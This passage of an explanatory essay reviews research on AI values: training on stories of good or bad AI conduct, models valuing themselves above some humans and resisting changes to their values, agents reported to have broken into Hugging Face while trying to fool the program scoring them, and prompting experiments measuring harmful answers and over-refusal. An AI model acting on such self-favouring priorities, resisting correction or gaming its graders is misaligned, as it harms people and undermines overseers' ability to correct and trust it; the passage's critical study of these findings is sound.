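Removing the writing about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Adding bad examples did little harm, and none in situations the stories had not covered. Future models will be trained on Zhao's own warnings, but on this evidence he has no reason to stop publishing them.

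A model choosing at random between two options would make the bad choice half the time. The version that read ordinary web text did only slightly better than chance, and the version with the bad stories did no better. These averages do not show a settled preference for bad conduct, though they could hide consistently bad choices on some questions and good ones on others. The models may have had little idea what an AI should do until they read about some that behaved well.

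Zhao would rather leave an AI without values than teach it ours. The experiment does not test that advice directly, because even the version trained on almost no text about AI was trained on plenty of text about people. Still, training on good examples had a much larger effect than leaving out text about AI. Those examples showed how an AI ought to behave rather than how people usually do, which fits the reply that developers can teach an AI people's ideals without teaching it to copy their conduct.

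All four versions were then trained in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on the good stories made the bad choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the version trained on the bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away in a model that has been exposed to plenty of it. This seems to fit Chao Liu's view that an AI has to learn about bad intentions as well as good ones. But these were small models choosing between two written answers, and a large one acting in the world might behave differently.

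Later training can also add something that the human writing did not contain. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) compared eight models' answers to an 18-item psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive with those of 5,171 adults. On average, the models' answers were bleaker than people's on all four. Before its later training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave answers within the human range for how good, safe and alive the world is, but afterwards its answers fell below that range.

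Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to expect harm in all sorts of requests may come to see the world as harmful, much as a police officer might after years of dealing only with crime. They compared only one model with an earlier version of it, and the adults in the study were mostly American volunteers. If they are right, though, some of an AI's negative view of people would come from our attempts to make it safe rather than from what it learned about human nature.

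The same researchers asked the models 42 further questions about morality, society and reality, and the models agreed on about half of the possible positions. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, endorsed collectivism. This slightly supports Feng Xiang's claim that the people who train machines will give them different values.

### Putting a price on lives

An AI could learn selfish priorities from humans without sounding malicious. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such priorities in 23 language models. They drew up 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had the models choose between pairs. They presented each pair in both orders, then scored every event so that a model usually chose the higher-scoring one.

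The scores fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'. The largest models had circular preferences, in which they preferred one event to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

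Mazeika and colleagues used the scores to work out how many lives of one kind a model would give up for a life of another kind. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the score for saving N lives, where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b vary by country. For example, if a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, then saving one person in Japan scores ln(1) + 2.3 = 2.3. Saving ten people in the United States scores ln(10), which is also about 2.3, so the model in this example would give up ten American lives for one Japanese life.

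Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly this rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. They call this a degree of selfishness. If they are right, a machine with no selfish genes has learned to put itself ahead of some people.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted that these were real preferences, because the models had not been free to decline to choose. They repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o for 11 countries. GPT-4o ranked the countries when it had to favour one over another, but when they added the option "No preference", it chose that option for every pair, treating all the lives as equal.

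The two results are compatible, and the disagreement is over which reveals more about the model's values. A model with no preference should have split its forced choices evenly, and GPT-4o did not. But people who must choose between two identical cups often take the one on the right, and we wouldn't conclude that they value it more. On the other hand, a well-trained assistant would answer "No preference" whatever its forced choices showed. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny having such a ranking if asked directly.

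Other findings by Khan and colleagues strengthen this doubt. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, changing only the order of the possible answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Khan and colleagues do not claim that all such tests are worthless, and they did not repeat the comparison between AIs and people. So nobody has refuted the finding that GPT-4o favoured itself, but it came from the same forced-choice method, and I would not rely much on it.

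Not all the priorities that Mazeika and colleagues found were bad. Larger models tended to rate outcomes lower when an AI gained power by force. Zhao's account of greedy human nature would not lead us to expect this from a machine that had learned from us. Larger models were also less willing to accept big changes to their values, as goal preservation predicts, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

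An AI's actions are better evidence of its values than its answers to a questionnaire. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded for the testing organisation METR that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to understand and fool the program that scored their work. That behaviour looks more like indifference to people than a judgement about them.

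### Asking a model to be selfless

Nobody has built the mind without preferences that Zhao hopes for, and the nearest experiment so far only asked an existing model to reason in Buddhist terms. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) starts from four ideas. Emptiness means that nothing has a fixed essence, so an AI should treat all its goals and beliefs as provisional. Non-duality means there is no fundamental separation between oneself and others. Mindfulness is constantly watching one's own thinking, and boundless care is concern for the suffering of every being.

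The first two ideas address fears about superintelligence. An AI that was not rigidly attached to its goals would be less likely to pursue one at everyone else's expense, and an AI that saw no deep difference between itself and others would have no separate interests to protect. Laukkonen and colleagues want to build these ideas into how an AI understands the world, because they expect rules imposed from outside to fail once the AI is much smarter than we are.

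Their experiment was much simpler. They gave GPT-4o 100 harmful or risky requests, first unchanged and then with instructions based on the Buddhist ideas. For example, one request was for the easiest way to damage another person's reputation. Without the instructions, the model mentioned ethics but gave some advice on how to do it. With all four ideas in the instructions, it suggested an honest conversation.

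An evaluator scored each answer out of 100. The average was 59.4 without instructions and 74.7 with all four ideas together. Used alone, boundless care averaged 71.6, non-duality 71.3, mindfulness 69.4 and emptiness 64.7. The gain from emptiness was small enough to be chance.

The evaluator was GPT-4o itself, and harmfulness counted for only 20 per cent of the score. Another 40 per cent rewarded depth of wisdom, an empathetic tone and constructive guidance, which a model would supply if told to be wise and compassionate. If the instructions had raised those three marks by 38 points each and changed nothing else, that would account for the whole gain of 15.3 points.

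The later study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the first, avoids part of this problem. They gave their eight models a 171-word version of the four ideas, along with 300 dangerous requests about subjects such as chemistry and medicine. A different model then labelled each answer simply as safe or unsafe. Without the ideas, three models nearly always gave safe answers, and the other five did so between 36 and 72 per cent of the time. Adding the ideas sharply raised the share of safe answers.

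A model could get a perfect score on that test by refusing everything, so the researchers also tried harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The Buddhist ideas made the models refuse only a few more of these. Telling the models that they were tax accountants who helped clients evade taxes also produced many more safe answers, but largely because the models refused far more requests of all kinds.

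Lopez-Sola and colleagues also let two copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages with no set task. Four of the seven models drifted into meditative, symbolic language. The developer Anthropic had already noticed this tendency in its own models and called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Models generally gave safe answers more often after these conversations, and the improvement was larger after conversations that ended in bliss. But the blissful conversations came mostly from different models than the others, and in one model a conversation about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers. Perhaps almost any long, calm conversation would make a model's answers safer.

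Even the better of these experiments shows little about Zhao's selfless mind, because a prompt does not remove a model's preferences. GPT-4o's developers had already trained it to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and the Buddhist instructions acted on that trained character. A model without preferences would refuse nobody, so every improvement in these scores is a sign that the model has preferences. Boundless care may have scored higher than emptiness because it tells the model what to want, while emptiness tells it not to hold on to what it wants. One small test of one model can't establish that, and the difference was only 7 points.

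Prompting also doesn't change the trained model. A model that shows concern for others when prompted may not show it without the prompt, and another prompt could make it act harmfully. The agents in Zeng Yi's experiments at least drew their concern for others from their own experience, while these models drew theirs from a paragraph that the next user could leave out. Laukkonen and colleagues also didn't test whether a model would keep the paragraph if it could delete it, which is what Zhao and Hinton disagree about. They call their test a pilot and hope to train the ideas into future systems. They accept that sceptics may doubt whether a machine without consciousness can understand emptiness, but think that behaving as if it did could be enough.

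If training did work, emptiness might cause another problem. An AI that held every goal lightly would hold its concern for people lightly too, and someone with a clever argument might talk it out of that concern. For much the same reason, Dale and Saad wanted an AI to err on the side of changing its values too little. Laukkonen and colleagues combine emptiness with boundless care, so their AI would have to treat all its goals as provisional and still never give up caring, which some Buddhists spend their whole lives trying to do.
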